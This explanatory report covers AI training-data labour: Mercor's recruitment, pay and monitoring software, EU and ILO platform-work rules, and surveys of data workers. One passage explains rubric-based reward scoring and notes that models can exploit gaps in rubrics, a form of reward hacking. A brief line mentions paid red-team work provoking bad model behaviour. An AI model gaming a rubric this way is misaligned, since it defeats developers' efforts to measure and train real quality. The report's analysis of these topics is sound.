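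Scale's sponsorship doesn't make the estimate wrong, but "earning opportunities" is a broad measure that could include someone who made $20 in an afternoon as well as someone who worked all year. The figure of 9,000 full-time jobs better indicates how much steady employment the industry provides. The report also forecasts a $19 billion American market by 2030, while a market research firm cited by Silva expects $10.2 billion for the sector by 2034. These forecasts are too far apart for either to be a good basis for predicting how much work there will be.

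### New rules in Europe and at the International Labour Organization

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives workers another route to employee status. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls its workers, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies to work performed in the EU wherever the platform is based, so Scale isn't exempt for lacking a European headquarters.

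Outlier's workers could argue that they are employees, because timers, automated allocation and restrictions on what they may discuss all look like control. But they can refuse projects, and one contractor told AlgorithmWatch that nobody else decided their hours or how they worked. Courts in different countries may well reach different conclusions, because each country has its own definition of employment.

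The directive's rules on automated management may help micro-task workers more, since most of them also protect people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make important decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. An EU resident in the same position as the Indian worker who lost $20 to $30 could use these rights without first proving that Outlier was an employer.

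The directive also requires countries to protect people who reach a platform through an intermediary. This requirement could cover Europeans who work on UHRS through Clickworker or Appen. But the directive's definition of a platform refers to a service provided at a customer's request, and Microsoft runs UHRS for its own use. A court might therefore have to decide whether UHRS qualifies.

Workers generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Those in countries that missed the December deadline therefore have to wait, though EU data protection law already applies to them. The directive doesn't cover Scale's workers in Kenya or the Philippines.

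The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has been preparing rules with a wider reach. Its annual conference agreed in June 2025 that these should be a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The standard was still in development when Silva described it that March. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so a Filipino annotator would benefit only after the Philippines ratified the convention and enforced it against a company that can move the work abroad.

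## Mercor: recruiting professionals through adverts and AI interviews

Mercor, a vendor based in San Francisco, recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers, screenwriters and other professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Like Outlier's workers, they are independent contractors. When Mercor began recruiting heavily in 2025, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, criticised Scale AI and said that treating excellent people well mattered more than anything else in this market. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. Those who joined Mercor in that period said it paid better than its rivals and gave them human supervisors who answered questions, but many said the good conditions did not last.

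### Why developers started paying professionals

Early chatbots learned from thousands of people who wrote sample answers and graded outputs. By about early 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry worried that this method produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because software can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model practise by trial and error. No program can check whether a financial analysis is good in the same way, so developers began paying professionals to write down exactly what a good one must contain.

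Models had also become good enough to do some of the simpler work, such as routine search rating. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody discusses why AI developers need these lists of criteria, or rubrics, more than raw text, and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. Rubrics can take a lot of labour to write. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria (about 185 each) for HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

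Developers often want only tasks that their models fail. Mercor's workers call these tasks "stumpers". One worker who tried to make models fail by requesting inventory dashboards told Dzieza that it sounded easy but was really hard, because models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve advanced physics problems and then recommend changing between train lines that don't connect.

### A grading list for a private equity task

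*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes Mercor's own test of professional work, which Mercor published with an example rubric. In the example task, the investment firm TPG is considering buying a European wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model receives a spreadsheet and must work out what TPG and its investors would earn if they sold the business in 2028, at 15 times its annual earnings, or in 2029, at 16 times. The rubric has ten criteria, one for each figure below, with the accepted range in brackets.

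| What the answer must calculate | Sale in 2028 | Sale in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' annual return | 29.79% (29.49–30.09) | 27.36% (27.09–27.63) |
| Investors' money back, as a multiple of what they put in | 2.84 (2.81–2.87) | 3.35 (3.32–3.39) |
| Fund manager's share of the profit, in thousands of dollars | 16,671 (16,505–16,838) | 21,228 (21,016–21,441) |
| Share of the gain due to higher earnings | 17.64% (17.46–17.81) | 18.54% (18.35–18.72) |
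| Share of the gain due to a higher price relative to earnings | 73.88% (73.14–74.62) | 70.81% (70.10–71.52) |

Each criterion is specific enough for another language model to mark it as a pass or a fail. Writing a rubric takes more expertise than applying it, because the author has to solve the problem first. Mercor estimates that professionals would need an average of 2.7 hours for each task in the test. Reviewers checked both the tasks and the rubrics.

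Mercor uses this list to test models, but a developer can train on lists of the same kind by turning the marks into a single score, or reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in simplified notation is

R = (P + N) / T.

Every criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. P is the total weight of the positive criteria the answer meets. Ignoring minus signs, N is the total weight of the faults the answer avoids, and T is the total weight of all the criteria.

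Suppose each of the ten figures has a weight of 1, and the developer adds a criterion with a weight of −2 for inventing data that isn't in the spreadsheet. An answer with seven correct figures and no invented data scores (7 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. The same answer with invented data scores 7 / 12, or about 0.58.

The developer has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. If four attempts score 0.50, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.83, the average is about 0.67, and training makes answers like the two above it more likely and answers like the two below it less likely. NVIDIA's workers had to read every pair of answers they judged, but developers can use a rubric to score thousands of attempts that its author never sees. This helps to explain why they will pay for several hours of a banker's time to get one rubric.

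A model earns marks only for what the rubric's author thought to include. In the TPG task, a model could get full marks for ten correct numbers without explaining how it reached them. Longer rubrics leave fewer gaps but take more work to write. The bankers who wrote criteria for *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, received templates that needed only a key value filled in, as well as drafts from a language model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the whole rubric from a reference answer, dividing the criteria into essential points, important points, optional points and common pitfalls. Experts may therefore end up checking rubrics more often than writing them.

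### Katya's route to Mercor

Katya, a pseudonym Dzieza uses for one of the workers, had been a freelance journalist and then moved into content marketing, where AI automated much of her work. She saw a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page.

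Some weeks later she still had no job, and she received a message suggesting that she apply to Mercor. This time she looked the company up, and she did the interview. Melvin, a male voice with no face, asked specific questions about her CV, and she found the conversation strange but mostly pleasant. A few weeks later, Mercor emailed her an offer. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

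Mercor then added her to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote requests someone might make to a chatbot, then the ideal answers, then detailed rubrics. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers called the customer only "the client". Katya enjoyed the work and said it was "like having a real job".

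Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to pay the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Several days later, at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered her another project, with an introductory video call starting 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake.

### Referral bonuses and automated interviews

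Mercor pays bonuses of several hundred dollars for referrals, so other people have a reason to advertise its jobs. Crossing Hurdles may have been after such a bonus, though Katya's story isn't enough to establish that. Some people promoted Mercor so persistently that several Reddit forums banned any mention of it. Screenwriters also heard about it from each other. *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay in WIRED, is by a screenwriter who was short of money in early 2025 after a producer failed to pay a six-figure sum. The screenwriter saw a comment in a writers' Facebook group saying that Mercor paid $150 an hour and calling it "easy money".

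Mercor's AI interview dates from its earlier business as a recruitment agency. The founders built a 20-minute structured video interview in 2023 because they could no longer match candidates by hand, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Mercor also asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

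Because an AI conducts its interviews, Mercor is not limited by recruiters' time. It can interview far more applicants than it has work for, at little cost to itself, but each applicant still gives up time. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three.

Mercor was more selective with the people who built its private equity task and others like it. It looked for long professional experience, interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, and then paid the best of them to take a one- to two-hour test in writing tasks and rubrics. The project used 137 experts, who averaged more than seven years' experience, and Mercor removed those who performed poorly. Applicants for such a project have a better chance of being paid for their effort than someone answering a general advert for copywriters.

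### From Indian engineers to a $20 billion company

Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in 2023, when all three were 19. They matched software developers in India with American start-ups, using WhatsApp and online spreadsheets. The first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Contrary Research says Mercor kept about 30 per cent, which would have left the developer about $350. That percentage was for placing an engineer, so it may be a poor guide to what Mercor keeps on data projects today.

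AI developers then began asking the company for professionals who could produce training data, and in 2024 and 2025 supplying them became its main business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all been clients. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025. On 10 November 2026 it announced it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). It now also sells to large companies outside the AI industry, which want to test and train AI agents on their own work.

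Foody writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train AI models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Mercor had earlier told Dzieza that about 30,000 people work in a typical week, which is 0.6 per cent of five million. Some of the rest have presumably worked for Mercor at some point, and others may only have signed up or talked to Melvin.

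At $4 million a day, the 30,000 workers would earn an average of about $133 each a day. This average can hide large differences in pay, because it combines specialists on high rates with people doing much simpler work, and people who work a full day with those who work half an hour.

### Advertised pay on 4 December 2026

Every hour, the job board AITraining.jobs reads the public listings of the AI training platforms it tracks, and it publishes the median rates they advertise. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles had a stated hourly rate, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The figures for each field show how much advertised pay can depend on the platform.

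| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Part of the pay gap may come from where each platform hires, since one recruiting in low-wage countries can advertise lower pay. But large gaps remain among roles open to people in the United States, where the best-paying platform for a typical kind of work advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying. Mercor wasn't always near the top. For testing models' safety by trying to provoke bad behaviour, it advertised a median of $50 to Americans, the lowest of the platforms compared, while AfterQuery advertised $150.

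These are a job board's own figures for adverts, not earnings. The listings don't show how many people were hired, how many hours they worked or what they were ultimately paid. The figures leave out roles that state no hourly rate, which could push the medians up or down.

Headlines about AI training pay tend to cite the highest rates. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* found that one radiologist could earn about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives an even higher top rate. Mercor's own guide for applicants, *AI Trainer Salary*, estimates the average at $31 an hour in early 2026, with a quarter of trainers earning no more than about $21.

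### Why the hourly rate is a poor guide to income

Part-time work at a high hourly rate can bring in less than an ordinary full-time job. In December 2026 the recruitment company Weekday advertised for AI experts to conduct technical interviews at $50 to $60 an hour, for about ten hours a week (AITraining.jobs, *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert*). That is $500 to $600 a week at most, while 40 hours at $15 an hour would bring in $600.

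Contractors can also lose paid hours within a project. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour in advance, and everyone "would drop what they were doing and jump on them like piranhas". Between batches, people asked supervisors for more hours and talked about their rent. Her third project was almost the same as her first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time.

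Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to described tasks getting harder, deadlines getting shorter and pay falling. A retail specialist saw the target time for one task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She eventually switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write questions that chatbots couldn't answer.

The software, called Insightful, recorded working time to the second. It could deduct minutes it classed as unproductive, and it prompted people who stopped typing to say whether they were working. A former television producer, whom Dzieza calls Chris, had seen colleagues disappear after admitting that a task had taken too long, so he turned Insightful off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over. Someone on $50 an hour who records the four hours allowed for a task and works two more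 unrecorded earns $33.33 an hour. Mercor would see only that the worker had stayed within the limit, which might encourage it to keep the limit unchanged.

Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that the software makes sure contractors work during the hours they bill for and don't use AI to critique AI, which it has caught some people doing. The concern is reasonable, because clients are paying for human expertise and the retail specialist did use AI this way, though she did so to meet a deadline that Mercor had more than halved.

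AI developers cause some of the instability. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, orders data from chemists, then pauses the project to see whether the first batch helped. It may return with different instructions that make each task take longer, so the vendor's price no longer covers the work and the vendor cuts pay or demands more speed. A senior employee at one large data company told Dzieza that every vendor has "some kind of setup whereby they don't really make promises to people".

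Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, similarly said that projects can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. This explains cancelled projects, but it is a weaker answer to people whose managers wanted them available at all hours and threatened to remove them for being slow. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, alleging that its "extraordinary control" over them made them employees.

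### Thousands of people tagging videos

Mercor's biggest project in Dzieza's account needed very little expertise. About 5,000 people collected videos from Instagram Reels for Meta and tagged what was in them, for $21 an hour. One of them was Lindsay, a graphic designer and illustrator in her fifties who had lost 85 per cent of her usual work over the previous year and blamed generative AI.

In early November 2025 Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", although it had told workers to expect work until the end of the year. It then invited them to a new project, Nova, which was the same job for $16 an hour, 24 per cent less. Someone who worked 30 hours a week would have lost $150 a week. Mercor had also removed the help channels and direct messaging between colleagues, so thousands of people asked for instructions in the few remaining channels.

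The new rate of $16 an hour was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states but would let people already on the project continue. If a court hearing the class actions decided that these workers were employees, the new rate would be unlawful in California. Katya turned Nova down, but enough others accepted for the work to go ahead.

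Specialist projects have not replaced mass recruitment. Mercor's rival micro1 has looked for 10,000 people to review videos of robots, while also advertising for specialists. Its mathematics and science roles open to Americans on 4 December offered a median of $90 an hour. People with professional backgrounds also don't always get professional work. A journalist who worked for Invisible Technologies told the Reuters Institute that her tasks included anonymising people in images and identifying Urdu and English, and that her pay depended on how many she completed (*Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*).

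### Good money and training a replacement

Some people do well out of this work. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and a chemist whose assignments included demonstrating poker and singing. Chris said his first projects were pleasant and well paid, and by early 2026 Mercor was his only source of income. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a 61-year-old motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, spent months applying for full-time posts before Mercor appeared in his LinkedIn feed. For people in that position, the alternative may be no income at all, so they may feel both grateful for the work and resentful of it.

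Many also believe they are helping to automate their own professions. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told a colleague, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, joked that she was training AI to take her job, according to Futurism.

Demand for a worker's expertise can run out, as it did for a man with a master's degree in linguistics. He had written rubrics steadily for a year, but late in 2025 the models began to find the right papers however obscure the theory or language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, the same happened to his colleagues, and the project ended. When Dzieza spoke to him, he had been without work for five months and was seeing requests only for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

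Foody expects demand for specialised knowledge to grow as models improve, because the United States alone has more than 800 occupations and each includes work that nobody has yet tested models on. He may be right about total demand, and Mercor's growth so far supports him. But a linguist can't do a cardiologist's work when orders shift from one field to another, so total demand could keep rising for years while each group of specialists gets only a few months of work.

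Confidentiality makes it harder for Mercor workers to use their months of experience to get more lasting work. One Mercor agreement let workers describe their experience only in general terms, such as improving models for "a top AI lab". An Upwork freelancer, by contrast, can show the next client a history of completed contracts and reviews. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, argues that confidentiality keeps wages down because workers can't demand what they are worth without proof of what they have done.

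## Who the workers are and how they find the platforms

Nobody keeps a list of data workers from which researchers could draw a random sample. For *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018) surveyed workers for the ILO by posting the questionnaire as a paid task on five platforms and taking whoever accepted it first. Other researchers have recruited workers through unions or chat groups. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey sent to Kenyan workers through a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective, so everyone who answered already belonged to a network of workers.

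These methods affect the answers, especially about how people found the work. A survey posted on a platform misses everyone who tried to join and failed, and one sent to a chat group overrepresents workers who use chat groups.

### How DiPLab reached its Egyptian respondents

The survey of Egyptian data workers by Raymond and colleagues, for the research group DiPLab, is unusual in covering many people who have used UHRS. The researchers posted it as a paid task on two platforms in 2024. It was completed by 347 people on Microworkers between May and September, and by 292 on Clickworker in the second half of August. The survey had 133 questions in Arabic and took about half an hour. About 300 more people answered only part of it, so the number of answers varies between findings.

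UHRS was the most used platform. 385 respondents had worked on it at some point, equal to 41 per cent of everyone who started the questionnaire or 60 per cent of those who finished. But nearly half the responses came from Clickworker, which is a UHRS vendor, so UHRS would probably have ranked lower if the researchers had recruited through Upwork instead.

Recruitment may not explain the whole result. If all 385 finished the questionnaire, at least 93 came from Microworkers, because only 292 people finished it on Clickworker. UHRS's lead over Microworkers must be small, though, because at least 347 respondents had by definition worked on Microworkers. The survey is good evidence that UHRS is well known among Egyptians who do micro-tasks, but it can't show what share of them use it.

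DiPLab also defines data work broadly to include watching videos, liking posts and creating fake social media profiles for pay, because these activities generate data that recommendation systems learn from. Some respondents may therefore have done little of the labelling and rating that AI developers order.

### Mostly young, male and educated

Seventy-six per cent of the Egyptian respondents were men, and 74 per cent were between 18 and 34. Most were single. They lived all over the country, but mainly in Cairo and Alexandria. Seventy per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, often in science or a technical subject, although many of the tasks needed no degree. One participant in a later focus group wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree, because some workers believed that hiding their qualifications would get them more tasks.

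Nearly half of the workers in the study had another job, and almost two-thirds of those worked full-time in it. Elsewhere the study reports that only 10 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women had no other job. These figures are compatible only if many of the rest were in some other category, such as students, which is plausible in such a young group. The study also reports that 12 per cent of those with another job were in high-skilled occupations. That is 81 out of 666 people, but the study counts only 370 people with a formal job, which would make the share 22 per cent.

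Other surveys that recruited through platforms found a similar workforce. Berg and colleagues kept 2,350 responses in 2017, after excluding people who hadn't finished, hadn't paid attention or had answered more than once. A third of their respondents were women, but only a fifth of those in developing countries were. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret* summarises a survey of 934 Mechanical Turk workers, nearly two-thirds of whom were men.

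The pattern changed when a researcher also recruited through chat groups, and women made up 68.8 per cent of respondents. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 Latin American annotators through Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics, and workers' groups on WhatsApp and Signal, and asked participants to pass the survey on. Almost everyone who came through Mechanical Turk or Qualtrics was a man, so nearly all the women must have come through the chat groups.

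| Survey | Respondents | Recruited through | Men | Bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and colleagues | 639 complete responses, Egypt | Tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker | 76% | 70% |
| Berg and colleagues, 2017 survey | 2,350, in 75 countries | Tasks on five platforms | About two-thirds | 57% |
| UCLA Anderson Review | 934, about a third each from the US, India and elsewhere | Mechanical Turk | Nearly two-thirds | More than half |
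| Mushro | 30, Latin America | Mechanical Turk, Qualtrics and chat groups | At most 31% | Not given |

Mushro's percentages come from very few people. No whole number out of 30 gives 68.8 per cent, but 11 out of 16 does, so about half the respondents may have skipped that question. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company. The survey can't establish that most Latin American annotators are women, but it suggests that surveys posted on platforms may miss many women.

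The ILO survey has a different weakness as a guide to AI work. Only 8 per cent of its respondents did tasks that the researchers classed as training AI, although some of the transcription and data collection may have had the same purpose. The most common activity, which 65 per cent did, was answering surveys and taking part in experiments.

### Money, and how much they depend on it

Financial need was the main motive for 83 per cent of the Egyptians, and three-quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills. On average they earned $58.76 a month from platforms and spent 12.3 hours a week on them, or about 53 hours a month. That works out to $1.10 an hour. The study reports $1.22, possibly because the researchers averaged individual hourly rates, which gives more weight to people with few hours and good pay.

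The average is also higher than what a typical respondent earned. Almost half had made less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4 per cent had made more than $300. According to the study, women earned an average of $49 and men $54 in the three months before the survey. These are probably monthly averages, because as three-month totals they would come to less than $20 a month, which contradicts the $58.76.

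DiPLab points out that these workers earn less than half the Egyptian minimum wage of about $147 a month, but they also work far fewer hours than a full-time employee. At $1.10 an hour, someone working 40 hours a week would earn about $191 a month, so the low income is at least partly due to a shortage of work, or of time to do it. Among Berg and colleagues' respondents, 88 per cent wanted more platform work, on average 11.6 extra hours a week, and 58 per cent said there weren't enough tasks.

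The study's comparison with the ILO is misleading. It gives the ILO's 2018 figure of $4.43 an hour first as the average for all the workers surveyed and then as the average for developing countries. Only the first description is correct, and the figure covers only paid hours. When Berg and colleagues included time spent searching for tasks and taking unpaid tests, the average fell to $3.31 and the median to $2.16.

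| Hourly pay | Whom it covers | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|
| $4.43 | All ILO respondents, 2017 | Paid only |
| $3.31 | All ILO respondents, 2017 | Paid and unpaid |
| $1.33 | ILO respondents in Africa, 2017 | Paid and unpaid |
| $1.22 | DiPLab's Egyptian respondents, 2024 | Not stated |

The African figure is the closest match, and it is only 11 cents above the Egyptian one. The data therefore fit better with DiPLab's remark that hourly rates have stayed frozen than with the fall of almost three-quarters suggested by comparing $4.43 with $1.22. Inflation would still make a frozen rate worth less. The comparison is rough because the ILO's African respondents came from several countries.

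Later ILO research also found that half of online workers earned less than $2 an hour, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). The Star's *UN* (2021) reports that, in the same research, platform workers in developing countries earned 60 per cent less than those in developed countries, even after the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and the type of task. The research drew on surveys and interviews with 12,000 workers in 100 countries, but it covered several kinds of platform work besides data work.

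Workers vary widely in how much they depend on this income. It was the main source for 32 per cent of Berg and colleagues' respondents, while about 60 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers in the UCLA survey used it to supplement other work. In that survey, workers who relied on the platform rated it as fairer than part-timers did, even though they spent more time looking for tasks and felt more obliged to accept them. The researchers suspect that full-timers had worse alternatives, or none. If so, high satisfaction scores may be weak evidence of good conditions.

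The Egyptian women were also more likely than the men to have no other job, and 51 per cent of the women checked for new tasks more than once a day, compared with 38 per cent of the men. In the ILO survey, 13 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men said that caring for others meant they could only work from home. Mushro describes a mother in Caracas who logs in to Remotasks at four in the morning because the tasks may be gone if she is 15 minutes late.

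### Working on several platforms at once

Workers have a reason to join more than one platform, since tasks on any one of them can run out. Berg and colleagues found that 49 per cent had used at least two in the previous month, including 21 per cent who had used at least three. Many of those who had used only one said that starting on another meant more unpaid tests, more time learning how it worked, and building a reputation from nothing.

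Between 53 and 66 per cent of respondents recruited on Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific used several platforms, compared with 29 to 38 per cent of those recruited on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. The amount of work available on each platform probably explains much of the difference. People recruited on Prolific spent an average of 4.5 hours a week there and those on Clickworker spent 8.8, while Americans on Mechanical Turk spent 32.8.

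Several other figures give only limited evidence of how many workers use more than one platform at a time. The workers in the UCLA survey named 20 platforms besides Mechanical Turk, but the researchers had sought people who used more than one. Mushro reports that 71.4 per cent of workers had two or more jobs, but these may include jobs outside annotation, such as cleaning. DiPLab asked Egyptian workers which platforms they had ever worked on, so someone who left Appen for UHRS years ago is counted under both.

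Adding up the active workers on every platform also overstates the size of the workforce, because some people work on more than one. By the ILO's percentages, this method would count 100 workers as at least 170.

UHRS allows each worker only one account, so workers can't get more of its tasks by joining a second vendor, but they can also work on Prolific or Upwork.

### How people hear about the work

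**Internet search.** Most of DiPLab's respondents had found their platforms through an internet search, and most had worked on them for less than seven months. Searching works best for people who are already looking for online income and know roughly what to type. It also leads them to companies that let anyone register. DiPLab recruited from platforms of this kind, so workers hired by outsourcing firms through local contacts were unlikely to take part.

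The answer may also leave out an earlier step. If a friend mentions UHRS and the worker then looks it up, both "a friend" and "internet search" are accurate. Few people would search for "Universal Human Relevance System" unless they had already come across the name.

Gray and colleagues studied UHRS and three other platforms, and found that roughly a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers in both India and the United States had heard of the platform from a friend. The share was higher on LeadGenius, a platform for business research. The team analysed 1,364 surveys, including 684 from people who used UHRS, and interviewed 118 workers in India. *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions* (Kaiser, 2015) gives larger totals of 2,762 surveys and 190 interviews for the whole project.

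A friend can also show that a platform pays. Kumuda, a computer trainer in India, lost money to fake outsourcing jobs before she found Mechanical Turk. She was the first person in her area to use it, and her friends trusted it because she had tried it. Anand, a student in Chennai, learned about the platform from his friend Raja, who spent hours teaching him and wrote out keyboard shortcuts that Anand taped to the wall by his desk.

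Word of mouth tends to recruit people who resemble the existing workers. Most Egyptian respondents knew someone in the technology sector, usually a friend. Most of these connections were between men, and only 7 per cent were between women. DiPLab didn't establish that these friends had recommended data work, but if recommendations come through the same friendships, women will receive fewer of them.

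Some workers find the platforms through groups on Facebook, WhatsApp and other services. Joseph, a musician and student in Kerala, found Mechanical Turk through a Facebook community about online jobs, after trying several websites that turned out to be fake. Such groups reach people who have no friend in the business. Members can answer questions in a worker's own language and warn each other about clients who don't pay. But a newcomer may find it hard to tell an experienced worker from someone selling accounts, because both can post there.

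**Reddit and YouTube.** Reddit seems to matter more for finding good tasks than for discovering platforms. In 2015, its largest forum for Mechanical Turk workers was used almost entirely to share links to tasks, which are useful only to people with an account. The forum suits people who read English and can respond quickly. A YouTube tutorial can help beginners more because it shows them the screens before they register. However, its maker may earn a referral bonus and has little reason to say much about weeks without work. The number of people who join because of such videos is unknown.

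**Referral bonuses and job boards.** Bonuses like Mercor's encourage people to recruit former colleagues, so they are most useful for finding members of a particular profession. They also give people a reason to recommend a company even when it has no work. Job boards and LinkedIn adverts reach people who have a CV ready and expect something like a normal job.

**Training centres and public programmes.** *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) is based partly on almost 60 hours of observing classes at training centres that had long run courses for governments and international charities. Of its 34 participants, 15 did data annotation and 28 were men. Drawing on ten interviews in China and Australia, Yang (2026) reports in *An AI job boom?* that some companies recruit through local government schemes for disabled people. These workers are less likely to leave because they have few other options. Both routes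 can bring in people who would not have found the work by searching, but they also give the centre or official some influence over which platform a person joins.

### Networks among Mechanical Turk workers

Once people have an account, contacts can help them find better work. Gray and colleagues posted a 25-cent task on Mechanical Turk that asked people to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41 per cent came through online forums and 36 per cent through searching the site. On days when more than 100 people did the task, the forum share rose to 55 per cent. These busy days mostly coincided with forum posts recommending the task.

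Some Indian workers used missed calls to alert each other to work. Fareed, who supported his family through Mechanical Turk, belonged to a Facebook group of about 150 people. Whoever saw a good task rang the others and hung up before they answered, so nobody paid for the call.

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, paid workers a dollar each to help map such contacts and measure how common they were. Each participant chose a nickname and could add a link to another worker only by typing that worker's nickname, which they would normally have to get from the worker directly. This protected people's privacy and made it difficult to invent connections.

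Of the 10,354 workers who completed the task in August and September 2015, only 1,389 (13.4 per cent) had a link to another worker. Half of those had no more than two links, but one had 321. Many more workers (59 per cent) used forums, so most forum users apparently read or posted without getting to know anyone well enough to exchange nicknames. The true number of contacts was probably higher, because some people who talked to each other wouldn't have bothered to record it.

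About 91 per cent of linked pairs of American workers communicated through forums, while 77 per cent of linked pairs outside the United States used private channels such as messages, phone calls and meetings in person. Most connected Americans belonged to one large network, but most connected workers elsewhere were in small, separate groups that talked more about daily life and less about tasks. A tip posted on a big American forum might therefore never reach these groups.

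Connected workers had an average approval rate of 98.6 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent for the others. Among connected workers, 11.4 per cent had Amazon's Masters status, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Connected workers also tended to find the researchers' task earlier. Contacts may have helped them do better, or successful workers may stay longer and meet more people. Yin and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They warn that well-connected workers could use up the best-paid tasks before isolated workers see them.

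UHRS workers helped each other less, according to Gray and colleagues. Each vendor had its own discussion board, so workers at one vendor could hardly see who was working through another. The researchers thought this separation might help clients get independent judgements. It also makes it harder for workers to discover that a faulty test has blocked people at every vendor.

### What keeps people out

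Workers who know about a platform often can't use it, or can't take some of its tasks, because of where they live. Yang's interviewees in China couldn't use American platforms, and hiding their location with a VPN would have put their accounts at risk. Other platforms admit people from almost anywhere but let clients exclude countries from particular tasks. Workers from India, Nepal, Nigeria and Jamaica complained about this to the ILO. An Egyptian told DiPLab that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. That is one person's claim, and probably an extreme case, but Berg and colleagues also found that clients often reserved the best-paid tasks on Mechanical Turk for Americans.

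The variety of a language that people speak can exclude them from work, though less obviously than an English test does. Mushro reports that clients prefer the Spanish of Spain to Latin American varieties, and recordings by speakers in Spain can pay more than three times as much. A fluent Spanish speaker in Bogotá may therefore be able to join the platform without qualifying for its better-paid work.

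Even people who pass every test can have trouble getting paid. When Gray's team did its fieldwork, Amazon posted paper cheques to Indian workers, some of whom lived in towns without a bank. Others used a relative's business address because post didn't reliably reach their homes. Egyptian workers now face similar trouble with PayPal, and some rely on unofficial intermediaries abroad.

Platforms may also stop admitting people, as Prolific does with its waiting lists and Clickworker did when it took its UHRS assessment offline. People who are shut out then have a strong incentive to look for another way in.

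### Rented accounts and paid help

Joseph's case shows how an honest applicant can end up using someone else's account. Amazon rejected his application because his identity papers listed an old address. He bought an account from an agency, and Amazon soon suspended it. He then used the account of a man who no longer worked on the platform, and paid him 20 per cent of the earnings. Joseph kept about $330 a month, which helped him buy his mother a washing machine and invest in his father's shop.

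The arrangement suited both men, but it depended on trust. Amazon's payments went to the account holder, who passed on Joseph's share. If the account holder had kept the money or changed the password, Joseph could hardly have complained to Amazon, because he wasn't supposed to be using the account. The account holder also took risks, since work done under his name could affect his taxes and any rule-breaking would count against him.

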